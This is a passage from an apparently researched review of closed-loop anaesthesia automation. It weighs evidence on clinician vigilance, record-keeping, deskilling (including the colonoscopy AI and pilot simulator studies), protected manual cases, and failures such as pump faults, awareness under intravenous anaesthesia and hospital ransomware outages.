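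Anaesthesiologists have less attention to spare at the start of an anaesthetic. Weinger, Herndon and Gaba (1997), in *The effect of electronic record keeping and transesophageal echocardiography on task distribution*, used a similar light during 20 heart operations. Trainees took 57 seconds to respond before the breathing tube was in place and 31 seconds afterwards. Because the early work is mostly manual, a closed loop would free attention mainly during maintenance, when the anaesthesiologist already has more to spare unless something else is going wrong.

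### Workload under a closed loop

A trial sponsored by the university hospital in Angers, France, and published in 2014 directly tested whether a closed loop reduces the anaesthesiologist's work. It randomised 36 patients having vascular or thoracic surgery to two groups, both with a target BIS of 40 to 60. In one group, a closed loop adjusted the TCI targets for propofol and remifentanil in response to BIS. In the other, the anaesthesiologist adjusted them by hand. An independent observer recorded each time the anaesthesiologist looked at the BIS monitor.

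Anaesthesiologists using the closed loop looked at the BIS monitor or the controller less often (P < 0.05) and made fewer manual adjustments (P < 0.001) than those without it, during both induction and maintenance. BIS was in range 94% of the time with the closed loop and 74% without it. Mean arterial pressure averaged 88 mmHg with the loop and 78 mmHg without it, although patients in the two groups received similar amounts of both drugs.

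The trial's researchers concluded that the controller "strikingly frees the anesthesiologist from manual intervention". That is true almost by definition, because a loop that adjusts the targets leaves a person fewer adjustments to make. The protocol also created some of the work that the loop removed, because anaesthesiologists in the manual group had to keep BIS in range and therefore watch it more than many would in routine practice.

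It is harder to interpret the fewer looks at BIS. Both theories of supervision predict them, so the result can't decide between the two. Nobody asked the anaesthesiologists what the propofol concentration was or why it had changed, and the trial didn't test whether they would have noticed a fault. (Two of the researchers had patented the controller's algorithm, but these limits would apply whoever had run the trial.)

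Counting automatic adjustments may also overestimate the work saved. In a trial of sedation in intensive care, a controller changed the propofol rate about 39 times an hour, while staff working by hand changed it about twice, so the controller saved them only about two adjustments an hour. The saving depends more on how often a person would have looked at the monitor and decided to leave the dose alone. The Angers trial is useful because it counted at least some of those looks.

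A limited search for later studies found none that measured where anaesthesiologists look, how quickly they respond to a second task or whether they detect a hidden fault while a closed-loop system gives the drugs. It also found no simulation in which the automation or an infusion pump failed without warning. Such studies may exist, but they are not prominent in the literature.

The nearest gaze study, *Differing Visual Behavior Between Inexperienced and Experienced Critical Care Nurses* (Buehler, Herling and colleagues, 2021), concerns ventilators. It tracked the eyes of 28 intensive-care nurses in Zurich for about an hour each while their patients were on a ventilator that adjusts oxygen, pressure and breathing volume automatically. The nurses looked at the ventilator for 13% of the time, mostly at the ordinary settings and numbers and much less at the two panels that show how the automatic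 mode is controlling oxygenation and breathing. Nurses with more than a year's experience of the mode looked at the oxygenation panel for longer than the others.

So the nurses mainly checked the results of the automatic control and paid less attention to how the controller achieved them. An anaesthesiologist who did the same with a closed-loop blood pressure controller could miss a hidden bleed. But the study can't show whether the automation gave the nurses more time for their patients, because it had no comparison group with manual ventilation and Buehler and colleagues excluded every look at anything other than the ventilator.

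### What happened when computers took over the chart

Automatic record-keeping is the closest thing to automation that researchers have tested properly on anaesthesiologists. An anaesthesiologist using a paper chart reads the vital signs off the monitor and writes them down every few minutes, whereas an electronic system records them automatically. In 1986, a letter to the journal *Anesthesiology* warned that computerised records might be dangerous, because clinicians who no longer had to write the numbers down might pay them less attention. However, Bainbridge's remark that people can record numbers without noticing them suggests that paper charts never did much to keep clinicians attentive.

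Three studies from the 1990s found no loss of vigilance. In *Manual record keeping is not necessary for anesthesia vigilance* (1995), Loeb observed nine trainees during 36 operations, in half of which an assistant kept the record. The trainees were equally good at detecting an abnormal value in a made-up variable on the monitor whether they or the assistant kept the record.

Allard, Dzwonczyk and colleagues (1995), in *Effect of automatic record keeping on vigilance and record keeping time*, used a test closer to real awareness. In 55 operations, a physician walked in unannounced, asked the anaesthesiologist to turn away from the monitors and had them recall eight of the patient's vital signs. Automatic record-keeping made no significant difference to the answers. It also saved little time, because a badly designed interface used up most of the potential gain. Anaesthesiologists spent 14.1%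 of the operation on record-keeping with paper and 12.4% with the automatic system.

Weinger and colleagues got a better result. After the breathing tube was in place, trainees using electronic records spent less time charting and more time watching the monitors and talking to the senior anaesthesiologist. This supports the idea that freed attention goes to the patient, although the trainees did not respond to the warning light any faster. They also knew that an observer was recording everything they did, which would discourage them from using the spare time for non-clinical activities such as reading.

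All three studies are small, and two of them used signals with no clinical meaning. Loeb later tested whether this matters by having ten trainees watch either for the number 10 in a meaningless display or for an impossible systolic blood pressure of 444. As he reported in *APSF Grant Funds OR Vigilance Studies* (1995), response times to the meaningless number varied with how much the trainees watched the monitor, while response times to the false blood pressure varied with their workload. He concluded that a clinically relevant signal may be the better measure of vigilance. Even so, a quick response to a blood pressure of 444 shows only that someone has seen the number, not that they would recognise a plausible but wrong reading, such as a BIS of 50 in a patient whose true value is 38.

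Tse, Li and colleagues (2020) tested the question more realistically in *Comparison of the Effects of Automated and Manual Record Keeping*. They randomly assigned 20 anaesthesiologists at a Hong Kong hospital to automatic or manual record keeping, ten to each group. Each took over the anaesthetic for a simulated leg amputation from a senior colleague and looked after the patient for 45 minutes. The patient reacted to the tourniquet and later bled. To test vigilance, a nurse made a suction tube sound six times as if it were clearing blood from the wound. To test situation awareness, a researcher phoned with nine questions about the patient.

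| Outcome | Automatic records | Manual records |
|---|---|---|
| Suction sounds noticed | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Awareness questions answered correctly (median) | 88.9% | 88.9% |
| Self-rated workload, out of 100 | 34.2 | 46.7 |
| Share of time on tasks spent entering data | 26.0% | 33.7% |
| Completeness of the record (median) | 100% | 75% |

Tse and colleagues conclude that automatic records reduce workload without compromising vigilance, but their trial was too imprecise to establish the claim about vigilance. Although each group noticed 34 of 60 sounds, individuals varied so much that the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 30 percentage points worse with automatic records to 30 points better.

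The awareness result is weaker still, as Tse and colleagues acknowledge. They calculated a power of 0.13, meaning that a trial of this size would have only a 13% chance of detecting a true difference as small as the one they observed. The questions were also too easy to separate the groups well, since the median anaesthesiologist in each got eight of the nine right. One question asked what would happen to the patient's haemoglobin without treatment, and the researchers accepted either "increase" or "decrease", with a suitable explanation for each. Another asked for the most likely cause of the patient's low blood pressure, so anybody who hadn't noticed that it was low would have learned this from the question.

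The difference in workload is more convincing, though its size is uncertain, with a confidence interval of about 1 to 24 points. Trainees at the hospital normally used automatic records and had to learn manual charting for the study, so the manual group may have found the work harder than someone used to paper would. Tse and colleagues also couldn't tell whether people spent the time they saved on the patient.

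The most important limitation in applying the record-keeping studies to closed loops is that something went wrong in every session. Tse and colleagues note that complacency might appear in uneventful cases, which they did not test. Automatic record-keeping is also a mild form of automation, because it takes over the copying of information while the anaesthesiologist still chooses every dose and sees how the patient responds. If the lumberjack effect holds in anaesthesia, a closed loop could do harm that an automatic chart does not. These studies are therefore some evidence against the fear that anaesthesiologists stop paying attention whenever a machine takes over a chore, but poor evidence that closed loops are safe to supervise.

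### Displays that show the patient as a figure

If automation weakens awareness, a better display might restore it. One attempt is Visual Patient, which shows vital signs as an animated figure. For example, the figure's skin turns purple when oxygen is low, and its body appears to give off heat when the temperature is too high. Its developers hope people can take in several vital signs at once, partly through peripheral vision, instead of reading one number after another.

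Garot and colleagues, who developed the display, tested it on 38 physicians and nurse anaesthetists. The participants watched a screen showing six patients, two of them critically ill, and then reported the state of 11 vital signs for each of those two. Some participants had 10 seconds to look, and others had 30.

| Median result | Conventional display | With the animated figure |
|---|---|---|
| Vital signs recalled after 10 seconds, out of 22 | 7 | 11 |
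| Self-rated workload after 10 seconds, out of 100 | 77 | 67 |
| Vital signs recalled after 30 seconds, out of 22 | 15 | 16 |
| Self-rated workload after 30 seconds, out of 100 | 60 | 60 |

The differences after 30 seconds could easily be due to chance. The 10-second result is more relevant to practice, because 10 seconds for six patients is less than two seconds each, about as long as a real glance at a monitor. The improvement in that test did not extend to blood pressure and exhaled carbon dioxide, which people recalled more often with the conventional display. These were two of the signs that clinicians watched most in the study by Roche and colleagues, so the figure may help mainly with information that people would otherwise overlook.

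The test measured only perception and short-term memory. Participants had no other tasks while they watched the screen, and they didn't have to diagnose or treat the patients. Even with the figure, they recalled only half of the vital signs after watching for 10 seconds. That is worrying for hospitals that hope to have one anaesthesiologist watch several automated anaesthetics from a control room, although someone there could look for longer.

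This kind of display is also less suited to closed-loop control, because all 11 vital signs in the study describe the patient and none shows a drug dose. If a noradrenaline loop were masking a bleed, the figure would show normal blood pressure but not the rising dose. A version for closed-loop anaesthesia should also show how the controller is changing the dose, perhaps by comparing the current infusion rate with the rate an hour ago. An experiment would need to test whether this helps anaesthesiologists detect a hidden fault.

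### The missing experiment

A good experiment would recruit anaesthesiologists who are used to both closed-loop propofol and manually adjusted TCI, and randomly assign each of them to use one in a simulated operation. The first 90 minutes would be uneventful. Then, without an alarm, the loop would stop responding to BIS and hold the last propofol concentration. A few minutes later, the surgeon would start a more painful part of the operation, and BIS would rise. The main outcome would be how long the anaesthesiologist takes to realise that the patient needs more propofol and isn't getting it.

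This fault makes the comparison fair because a loop that has stopped adjusting the target works just like manual TCI. From then on, both groups have the same patient and effectively the same pump, and the main difference is that one group believes the machine is still responding. The fault is also realistic. At least one existing system deliberately holds its calculated drug concentrations when the BIS signal is poor, and *Preventive strategies for reducing intraoperative awareness* mentions two patients who became aware during surgery after an infusion pump malfunctioned without an alarm.

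The experiment should also include a problem outside the loop, where freed attention might help. Half of the participants in each group could face slow bleeding instead of a stopped loop. The blood would be visible in the suction canister before the monitor readings changed much. If both theories are partly right, the closed-loop group would be slower to recognise the stopped loop but quicker to recognise the bleeding. No participant should face both problems, because people who have just dealt with one will be looking for another.

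Participants would need weeks of practice with the loop beforehand. Complacency is more likely with highly reliable systems, according to research cited in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, and people need time to learn that a system is reliable. A newcomer would probably watch the loop nervously. In Buehler's study, nurses in their first year with the automatic ventilator mode were more afraid of making mistakes with it than experienced nurses were. The manual group would need to be equally well practised to avoid the problem Tse and colleagues had with paper charts.

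It would be harder to stop people from expecting trouble. The researchers could run several sessions in which nothing goes wrong and not tell participants which session matters. They could also describe the study in general terms, as Slagle and Weinger did when they told clinicians they were studying workload and vigilance but didn't mention reading. Asking questions by phone would give too much away, so assessors should judge the time to diagnosis from video of what the anaesthesiologist says and does. Hiding the pump's screen in the video would help keep assessors from knowing which group they are watching.

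The study would have to be much larger than the one in Hong Kong. Times to diagnosis are usually skewed, because a few people take very long, so it makes sense to compare their logarithms. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% level, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{(\ln r)^2}$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the times, and *r* is how many times longer one group takes than the other. Suppose σ is 0.6, which is a guess, and the researchers want to detect a 50% delay, such as six minutes instead of four. Each group then needs about 35 people, or 140 in total for the two problems. With only ten people per group, as in Hong Kong, the experiment could reliably detect only a delay that more than doubled the time. The analysis should count any participants who never find the fault as still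 searching when the session ends, because leaving them out would hide the worst failures.

A simpler study could come first, during real operations in a hospital that already uses a closed loop. Researchers could randomly assign operations to closed-loop or manual dosing. Using the method of Allard and colleagues, they would walk in unannounced and ask the anaesthesiologist to turn away from the screens. They would then ask for the current BIS and propofol rate, the rate an hour earlier, and the reason for any change. If supervising the loop mainly weakens comprehension, anaesthesiologists using it should recall the current values about as well as those dosing manually, but do worse on the earlier rate and the reason for any change.

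## What is known about loss of manual skill

A closed loop threatens some of an anaesthetist's skills much more than others, so it helps to consider four separately: hand skills, such as managing the airway and putting a cannula into an artery; titration, which means adjusting a dose by judgement until it suits the patient; diagnosing from incomplete signs; and deciding whether to take over from a machine.

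| Skill | Practice with a closed drug loop | Practice with the Hypotension Prediction Index (HPI) |
|---|---|---|
| Hand skills | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Titration | Very little during maintenance, and none at induction if the system automates that too | Mostly unchanged, though an alarm prompts the treatment |
| Diagnosis | Less, because the anaesthesiologist no longer sees how the patient responds to each change of dose | Less practice at anticipating low blood pressure, and a fixed protocol also helps to identify the cause |
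| Decision to take over | Only when the loop struggles | Only when an alarm seems wrong |

Anaesthesiologists who use a closed loop mainly lose practice at titration. Clinicians in the Bicêtre trial made 15 noradrenaline changes per operation under manual control. At that rate, an anaesthesiologist who used a loop for 200 operations a year would make 3,000 fewer changes. Many of these are trivial, but each one lets the anaesthesiologist see whether blood pressure responds as expected.

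The less often a closed loop needs intervention, the less practice anaesthesiologists get at taking over. In the Lille burn trial, they interrupted automatic remifentanil delivery in nine of 26 operations, which would be often enough to keep them in practice. If a loop needed intervention only once in 300 operations, an anaesthesiologist would take over less than once a year.

### Specialists who forget and trainees who never learn

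Natali (2025) distinguishes deskilling, the loss of an ability somebody once had, from "upskilling inhibition", in which reliance on AI keeps people, especially trainees, from developing the ability. Ong and colleagues call the trainees' problem "never skilling". A specialist who dosed propofol by hand for ten years before using a closed-loop system may become rusty but can probably relearn quickly, whereas a trainee who started with the system would have to learn manual dosing for the first time.

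A department could appear safe for years because its senior staff remember how to dose by hand, then lose that skill as they retire. Researchers can measure skill loss in specialists by testing them before and after their department adopts a closed-loop system. To find out whether trainees fail to acquire the skill, they have to compare them with others who learned without such a system.

A limited search found no study of either kind in anaesthesiologists who use closed loops or prediction tools. A hospital with electronic records could attempt one cheaply by comparing time in the target BIS range during manually dosed operations before and after it bought a closed-loop system. Patient selection would be the main difficulty, because if anaesthesiologists used the loop for easy cases and dosed the difficult ones by hand, their manual results would get worse even if their skill hadn't changed.

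### Techniques that anaesthesiologists have mostly given up

The evidence from anaesthesia is indirect and concerns older techniques that newer ones replaced. Prineas describes several, chosen from personal experience rather than a systematic search. One is general anaesthesia for caesarean section, which has largely given way to spinal anaesthesia. At one British hospital, the share of caesareans done under general anaesthesia fell from 76% in 1982 to 4.9% in 2006. At a Boston hospital it was 1% or less between 2000 and 2005, and many trainees finished their training without giving a general anaesthetic for a caesarean.

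Spinal anaesthesia avoids serious complications, so this change was probably good for most women. But sometimes a spinal fails or isn't possible, and the anaesthesiologist then has to give a general anaesthetic, perhaps to a woman whose airway proves difficult. These figures are good evidence that trainees lost practice at giving general anaesthetics, but they don't show how much worse the trainees performed when they eventually had to give one.

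Prineas also argues that the laryngeal mask, an easily inserted device that sits above the windpipe, has weakened skill in ventilating patients with a bag and face mask. In a 1993 study, volunteers with no resuscitation experience managed this in 43% of attempts after training. In a 2025 study of experienced emergency staff, only 4% of nurses and 1% of paramedics met European criteria for adequate ventilation. Prineas calls this a marked decline, but the two studies tested different people, apparently against different standards. None of the groups Prineas describes were anaesthesiologists.

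Trainees can use ultrasound to guide a needle to a nerve without learning the surface landmarks their predecessors used. If the machine breaks, they may have no other method. Trainees who use a videolaryngoscope, which shows the vocal cords on a screen, may likewise not learn the older method of looking directly into the throat. However, Prineas gives no measurements of landmark skill and accepts that ultrasound has made these nerve procedures safer and more successful.

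All of these are mainly hand skills, which closed-loop drug delivery does not replace. These examples support the general point that people stop practising what they no longer need, but they provide little evidence of how quickly an anaesthesiologist would forget how to adjust propofol.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known medical study of deskilling is from a different specialty, but it measured performance before and after exposure to AI. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced software to highlight possible growths in the bowel. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the software was on or off. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before and after its introduction.

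The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). This rate is the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience. After adjustment for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower.

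The detection rate in examinations with AI was 25.3%, higher than the 22.4% without it in the same period but lower than the 28.4% that the same endoscopists achieved before they had AI. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 points, so a rate of about 36% would have been unsurprising. Perhaps the endoscopists' own searching had deteriorated so much that the software only partly made up for it, or perhaps something lowered detection in all examinations after AI was introduced.

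A heavier workload is one possible explanation for the lower detection rate. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists, raising the number of examinations from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests that doctors may have had less time or been more tired. Budzyń and colleagues couldn't check this because they had no data on how long endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel. They also didn't know why more than a third of the patients had been referred. A comparison group of endoscopists whose hospitals hadn't bought AI would have helped with both problems.

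Osmani also doubts that somebody with 27 years of experience can lose a skill in three months, and suggests that the endoscopists may have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues themselves suggest that people who are used to AI may become less motivated and focused without it. They cite an experiment on mammograms in which physicians detected less when they merely expected AI support. The remedy depends on whether skill or attention was lost, because a lost skill needs retraining, while a reminder might be enough to restore attention.

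A longer study reached the opposite conclusion. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) followed one centre from 2021 to 2023, with detection software in half of its examination units, and analysed 4,712 patients. It tracked performance with a cumulative sum, which in its simplest form is:

$$S_n = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - p_0)$$

The running sum adds *x* − *p*₀ for each patient, where *x* is 1 if the endoscopist finds an adenoma and 0 otherwise, and *p*₀ is the expected detection rate. If *p*₀ is 0.25 and the endoscopist's true rate falls to 0.19, the sum drops by about 6 for every 100 patients, so a lasting decline appears as a downward slope. Detection without the software did not decline. Endoscopists who started with high detection rates maintained them, and those who started with low rates showed no significant change.

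The Japanese-registered study is larger and longer, but it took place at a single centre and excluded examinations by novices. It remains uncertain from the two studies whether AI reduces endoscopists' unaided performance, and neither study tested a machine that acts by itself. An endoscopist using AI still moves the instrument and decides what to remove, so the software is closer to HPI than to a propofol loop.

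Budzyń and colleagues conclude that if using AI makes doctors worse at working without it, trials that compare AI with the same doctors working unaided will exaggerate its benefit. Future trials of closed-loop anaesthesia could have this problem once the anaesthesiologists in the manual group normally use closed-loop systems.

### Pilots who flew without their automation

Aviation research is less directly related to medicine, but the skills it examines are more like those that a drug loop takes over. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots had almost 18,000 flying hours on average, mostly in highly automated aircraft. Only two said they at least sometimes practised with the autopilot off and without the flight director, which shows the pilot how to steer.

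The 16 pilots' manual flying skills were mostly intact. They made some errors of speed and altitude, but few were serious. They were much worse at navigating without the flight computer. Seven misjudged the point at which they should abandon the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a navigation error. Nearly all of them could operate the old navigation equipment, but they had more trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next.

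The researchers also introduced three instrument faults and turned off the system that would have warned about them.

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Identified the fault | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One altimeter lagged | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% left their assigned altitude |
| One heading indicator was wrong | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% left their assigned heading |
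| Every airspeed reading was wrong | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% triggered a stall warning |

Pilots nearly always noticed a problem but often failed to work it out in time. Titration seems more like navigating than steering, because the anaesthesiologist has to remember how much propofol the patient has had, estimate how much has yet to act and anticipate what the surgeon will do next. If the comparison holds, an anaesthesiologist who has relied on a closed-loop system for years would still set the pump competently but might struggle to keep up with changes in the patient's condition.

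However, Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once. Without an earlier test or a comparison group, they couldn't establish that the pilots had got worse, and finding a hidden fault may always have been harder than steering. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) provide better evidence of forgetting. They trained pilots to proficiency and tested them again after four months without flying. Manual skills lasted well, while cognitive skills deteriorated significantly. But those pilots had stopped flying, whereas anaesthesiologists who supervise a closed-loop system still see every dose on the screen.

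Casner and colleagues asked pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, and the correlation of 0.56 accounts for about 30% of the variation between them. The researchers suggest that pilots who follow what the automation is doing keep their skills better. But conscientious pilots may both concentrate more and navigate better, regardless of the automation.

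### What clinicians expect

Surveys show how worried clinicians are, but not whether they have lost any skill. *Artificial Intelligence in Perioperative and Pain Care* reports on the knowledge and attitudes of anaesthesiologists in six cities in Gujarat, India. Of the 800 sent the questionnaire, 385 replied (48.1%), about a fifth of them residents or senior residents. Those with a strong interest in AI may have been more likely to reply. An international survey, *Perceptions on artificial intelligence among anaesthesia and intensive care professionals*, found mostly positive attitudes. Respondents expected more reliable decisions, earlier warning of complications and possibly less work.

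Surveys in other specialties have asked about deskilling directly. In *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology*, 73% of 118 respondents worried that routine AI use would weaken procedural skills, and 83% thought it could hold back trainees. In *Artificial intelligence and ChatGPT literacy among surgical healthcare professionals*, 59% of consultants and 62% of residents agreed that AI could lead to over-reliance or deskilling. Agreeing that these effects could happen is easy, so the percentages are weak evidence of how likely they are.

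Clinicians' opinions of their own abilities might not help much either. In Casner's study, pilots who said they practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings handled the faults no better than those who didn't.

### Obsolete skills, teaching displays and simulators

One reply to all this is that losing a skill does no harm if nobody will need it again. That is sometimes true. The trainees in the Hong Kong record-keeping trial had to learn how to fill in a paper chart, and few people would call their lack of practice a danger to patients. For dosing, it depends on how often a person still has to do it. Let *b* be the average benefit of the loop per operation, *q* the share of operations in which somebody has to take over, and *h* the extra harm in those operations because that person is out of practice. The loop is worth the lost skill only if:

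$$b > q\,h$$

The AsisTIVA trial was planned on the expectation that about 5% of patients would need a switch to manual control. With *q* at 0.05, closed-loop control does more good than harm only if the extra harm per takeover is less than 20 times the average benefit. Loops would easily meet this condition if they clearly improved recovery, but the trials haven't shown that they do, so even a modest loss of skill could outweigh the benefit.

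Manual dosing is also still needed for many of the sickest patients, because Japan's regulator excluded them from AsisTIVA. This helps preserve the skill among anaesthesiologists who often treat such patients, but those who work mainly with healthy patients could lose the habit of dosing by hand.

Another reply is that a machine can show a learner what good dosing looks like. In TopMedTalk's *ANESTHESIOLOGY® 2026*, Shahid Ali, who directs cardiac anaesthesia at a veterans' hospital in Houston, says automatic vapour control helps with teaching because trainees can see gas flows, anaesthetic dose and cost in real time. This is plausible for vapours, where the display links the settings to the resulting concentration. But this is one anaesthesiologist's opinion, and he doesn't compare trainees who learned with and without the system.

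A propofol or noradrenaline loop is a poor example for trainees to copy. The Bicêtre loop adjusted the dose far too often for a person to imitate, and a trainee who copied a BIS loop would learn to react to the incision instead of preparing for it.

Trainees might learn more from the loop if they first wrote down the dose they would choose, then compared it with the loop's and explained the difference. Prineas suggests something similar for ultrasound, with trainees finding the landmarks by hand and then using the image to check, but found surprisingly little published work on whether this speeds up learning. Ong and colleagues go further, suggesting that trainees should perhaps not use AI tools until they are competent without them. They cite growing evidence that learners gain shallower knowledge with AI tools than by directing their own study.

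Simulation could replace some of the lost practice. Casner and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Boet and colleagues in the *British Journal of Anaesthesia*, which reported that complex procedural skills persisted for at least a year after a single realistic simulator session. This is encouraging for rare emergency procedures but may not apply to titration, which is more a series of judgements about one patient over several hours than a sequence of steps. The four-month losses in the 1971 pilot study suggest that such skills need more frequent practice.

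A simulator for titration also needs a simulated patient who responds realistically to propofol. Its designers would probably use the same kinds of imperfect drug models that guide TCI pumps. Trainees could become very good at treating the model's average patient and still be surprised by a real one. Varying the simulated patients widely and including false readings would help. *Artificial Intelligence in Anesthesia* recommends sessions in which trainees evaluate AI predictions and look for errors.

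### Protected manual cases

The most direct remedy is for clinicians to handle some operations manually. Ong and colleagues propose a minimum amount of practice without AI. They suggest that hospitals set quotas of such cases and use them to check each clinician's performance. They follow the example of aviation, where pilots are encouraged to fly by hand when the weather is good or the workload is low. They point out that few clinicians have their performance measured regularly after their final exams. One exception is Britain's screening programme for diabetic eye disease, which regularly tests the people who grade the images.

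In the pulmonology survey, 84% of respondents wanted training sessions without AI, but a limited search found no test of whether such sessions preserve skill in anaesthesia. Yuichi Mori, one of Budzyń's co-authors, told Scientific American that there is no established solution to deskilling.

A quota would be better for practice than for assessment. Suppose an anaesthesiologist gives 200 anaesthetics a year and keeps 20 of them manual. In *Anesthesia Management via an Automated Control System for Propofol, Remifentanil, and Rocuronium*, the time under adequate control in the manual group had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between patients. With that much variation, the 95% margin of error for a change from one year to the next is:

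$$1.96 \times 20 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{20} + \tfrac{1}{20}} \approx 12 \text{ percentage points}$$

A real decline of 6 points would usually go unnoticed. Pooling results from 20 such anaesthesiologists reduces the margin to about 3 points, so a department could detect a general decline even though it couldn't fairly judge an individual. Standardised simulator cases would be better for assessing individuals, because everyone would treat the same patient.

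Quotas also have a drawback, because patients in the manual cases will probably spend less time in the target range. This seems acceptable for the sake of keeping a backup, as long as nobody has shown that it harms them. Deciding which cases to do manually is harder. If anaesthesiologists follow the pilots' example and practise only in uneventful operations, they may be poorly prepared to take over during heavy bleeding. Trainees could start with uneventful cases and move on to harder ones with a senior colleague in the room.

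A hospital could test whether a quota of manual cases preserves skill by randomly assigning anaesthesiologists to the quota or to unrestricted use of the loop, and measuring their manual dosing in a simulator at the start and a year later. Comparing the two measurements would show whether anyone had lost skill, which neither Casner's study nor Prineas's examples can show. The results from the unrestricted group would show whether skill declines without a quota.

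## When the anaesthesiologist must work without the algorithm

An anaesthesiologist who does some cases by hand for practice knows in advance that the closed-loop system will be off. In a real takeover, warning may come days ahead or not at all, and what else has failed at the same time also matters.

| Situation | Usual notice | What the anaesthesiologist loses | What usually remains |
|---|---|---|---|
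| The patient is outside the system's licence | Days | The loop | All other equipment |
| A scanner, ambulance or small hospital has no loop | Hours, or minutes for an unplanned transfer | The loop, and often vapour and a BIS monitor | Pumps and basic monitors |
| The hospital's network or power fails | None, or days if planned | Records, test results, perhaps the loop's computer | Equipment with batteries, drugs in the room |
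| A signal becomes unreliable | An alarm, or none if the false value looks normal | Feedback for at least one drug | Pumps and the other monitors |
| A pump, line or data link fails | An alarm, or none | Delivery of a drug, or control over it | Vapour, a second vein, a hand-held syringe |
| The patient has anaphylaxis or bleeds heavily | Seconds to minutes | A target that suits the patient | The equipment, but little spare attention |

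Working without the algorithm causes the least trouble when the patient falls outside the system's licence, because the anaesthesiologist plans a manual anaesthetic from the start. AsisTIVA's approval, for example, excludes heart surgery and the sickest patients. Most of the documented harm comes from places without the usual equipment and from drugs that never reached the vein.

### Awareness during intravenous anaesthesia

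The fifth National Audit Project (NAP5) collected reports of patients in the UK and Ireland who had been aware during general anaesthesia. Cook and Nimmo, in *Total intravenous anaesthesia*, analyse the 28 reports in which an intravenous drug maintained anaesthesia for at least part of the time. Of the 27 patients who had an infusion, 25 had also received a muscle relaxant, so they could not move to show that they were awake.

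Eleven of the better-documented reports concerned propofol infusions in the operating room. In four of them, the propofol did not reach the patient as intended. Two cannulas failed, one anaesthesiologist swapped the propofol and remifentanil syringes, and another forgot to connect the propofol line before giving the muscle relaxant. In four more, the relaxant took effect before the propofol or outlasted it. The other three patients received too little propofol under non-standard regimens.

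There were few reports of patients waking because a correctly used TCI pump had given too little drug, which suggests that errors in the drug models are not a common cause of awareness. In the reports from outside the operating room, every anaesthesiologist had used a fixed infusion rate, in several cases 10 ml an hour. At the usual strength of 10 mg/ml, that gives a 70 kg patient 1.4 mg/kg/h. The manual scheme that Cook and Nimmo describe settles at 6 mg/kg/h, more than four times as much.

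One patient was given desflurane vapour during emergency surgery and then a propofol infusion for the journey to intensive care. The notes recorded no initial bolus, and the muscle relaxant was still working. The next day the patient remembered hearing voices and being unable to move. Two other patients were aware during MRI scans. Their pumps had sounded an alarm and stopped, probably because the extra tubing needed to reach into the scanner added resistance, and the anaesthesiologist was not beside the patient.

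An anaesthesiologist who moves a patient from a closed loop to a transport pump could make the same mistake. The safest precaution is to note the loop's recent propofol rate before disconnecting it. For a patient who has had no propofol, the scheme in Cook and Nimmo's chapter starts with a 1 mg/kg bolus, then gives 10 mg/kg/h for ten minutes, 8 mg/kg/h for another ten and 6 mg/kg/h from then on. For a 70 kg patient, this means a 70 mg bolus, then 1% propofol at 70, 56 and 42 ml/h. The scheme aims for a blood concentration of 3 micrograms/ml, and the patients in the original study averaged 3.67.

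### Pumps and lines

*Awareness during TIVA*, from the British anaesthesia safety group SALG, describes a patient whose line disconnected during total intravenous anaesthesia (TIVA), which uses propofol instead of vapour throughout. The patient later remembered being awake. The anaesthesiologist found the disconnection because BIS had risen despite increases in both propofol and remifentanil. Closed-loop software would have made those increases automatically.

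Clinical Services Journal's *Avoiding incidence of unintended awareness* lists 18 reported problems with the intravenous line during TIVA and 11 with pumps. Staff noticed eight of the pump problems immediately and changed the pump or managed it differently. In one case they discovered only at the end of surgery that the pump had not delivered the right amount. *Preventive strategies for reducing intraoperative awareness* cites a British analysis of 1,029 incidents with anaesthetic equipment, 53 of which involved infusion pumps. The causes included an undetected software error, a plunger not properly seated in the pump and a misread syringe size. The US FDA received about 56,000 reports of problems with infusion pumps of all kinds between 2005 and 2009, and manufacturers carried out 87 recalls.

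All of these are failures of ordinary equipment. A limited search found no case report of closed-loop software failing during a routine anaesthetic. PMDA also lists no such failure in AsisTIVA's licensing trial, but a rare fault could easily not occur in about 60 automated operations.

### Ransomware and the CrowdStrike outage

On 13 October 2021, ransomware locked every computer at Hillel Yaffe Medical Center, a 546-bed Israeli hospital. Abbou, Kessel and colleagues (2024) report in *When all computers shut down* that staff lost medical records, test results, old scans and the lists of patients on each ward. They wrote orders by hand, phoned through blood results and photographed scans with smartphones. Managers halted elective surgery until they had confirmed that the ventilators, intensive-care monitors and operating rooms were undamaged. Over eight weeks the hospital averaged 143 operations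 a week, compared with 243 in the same period of 2019, while the numbers of births and heart catheterisations did not change significantly.

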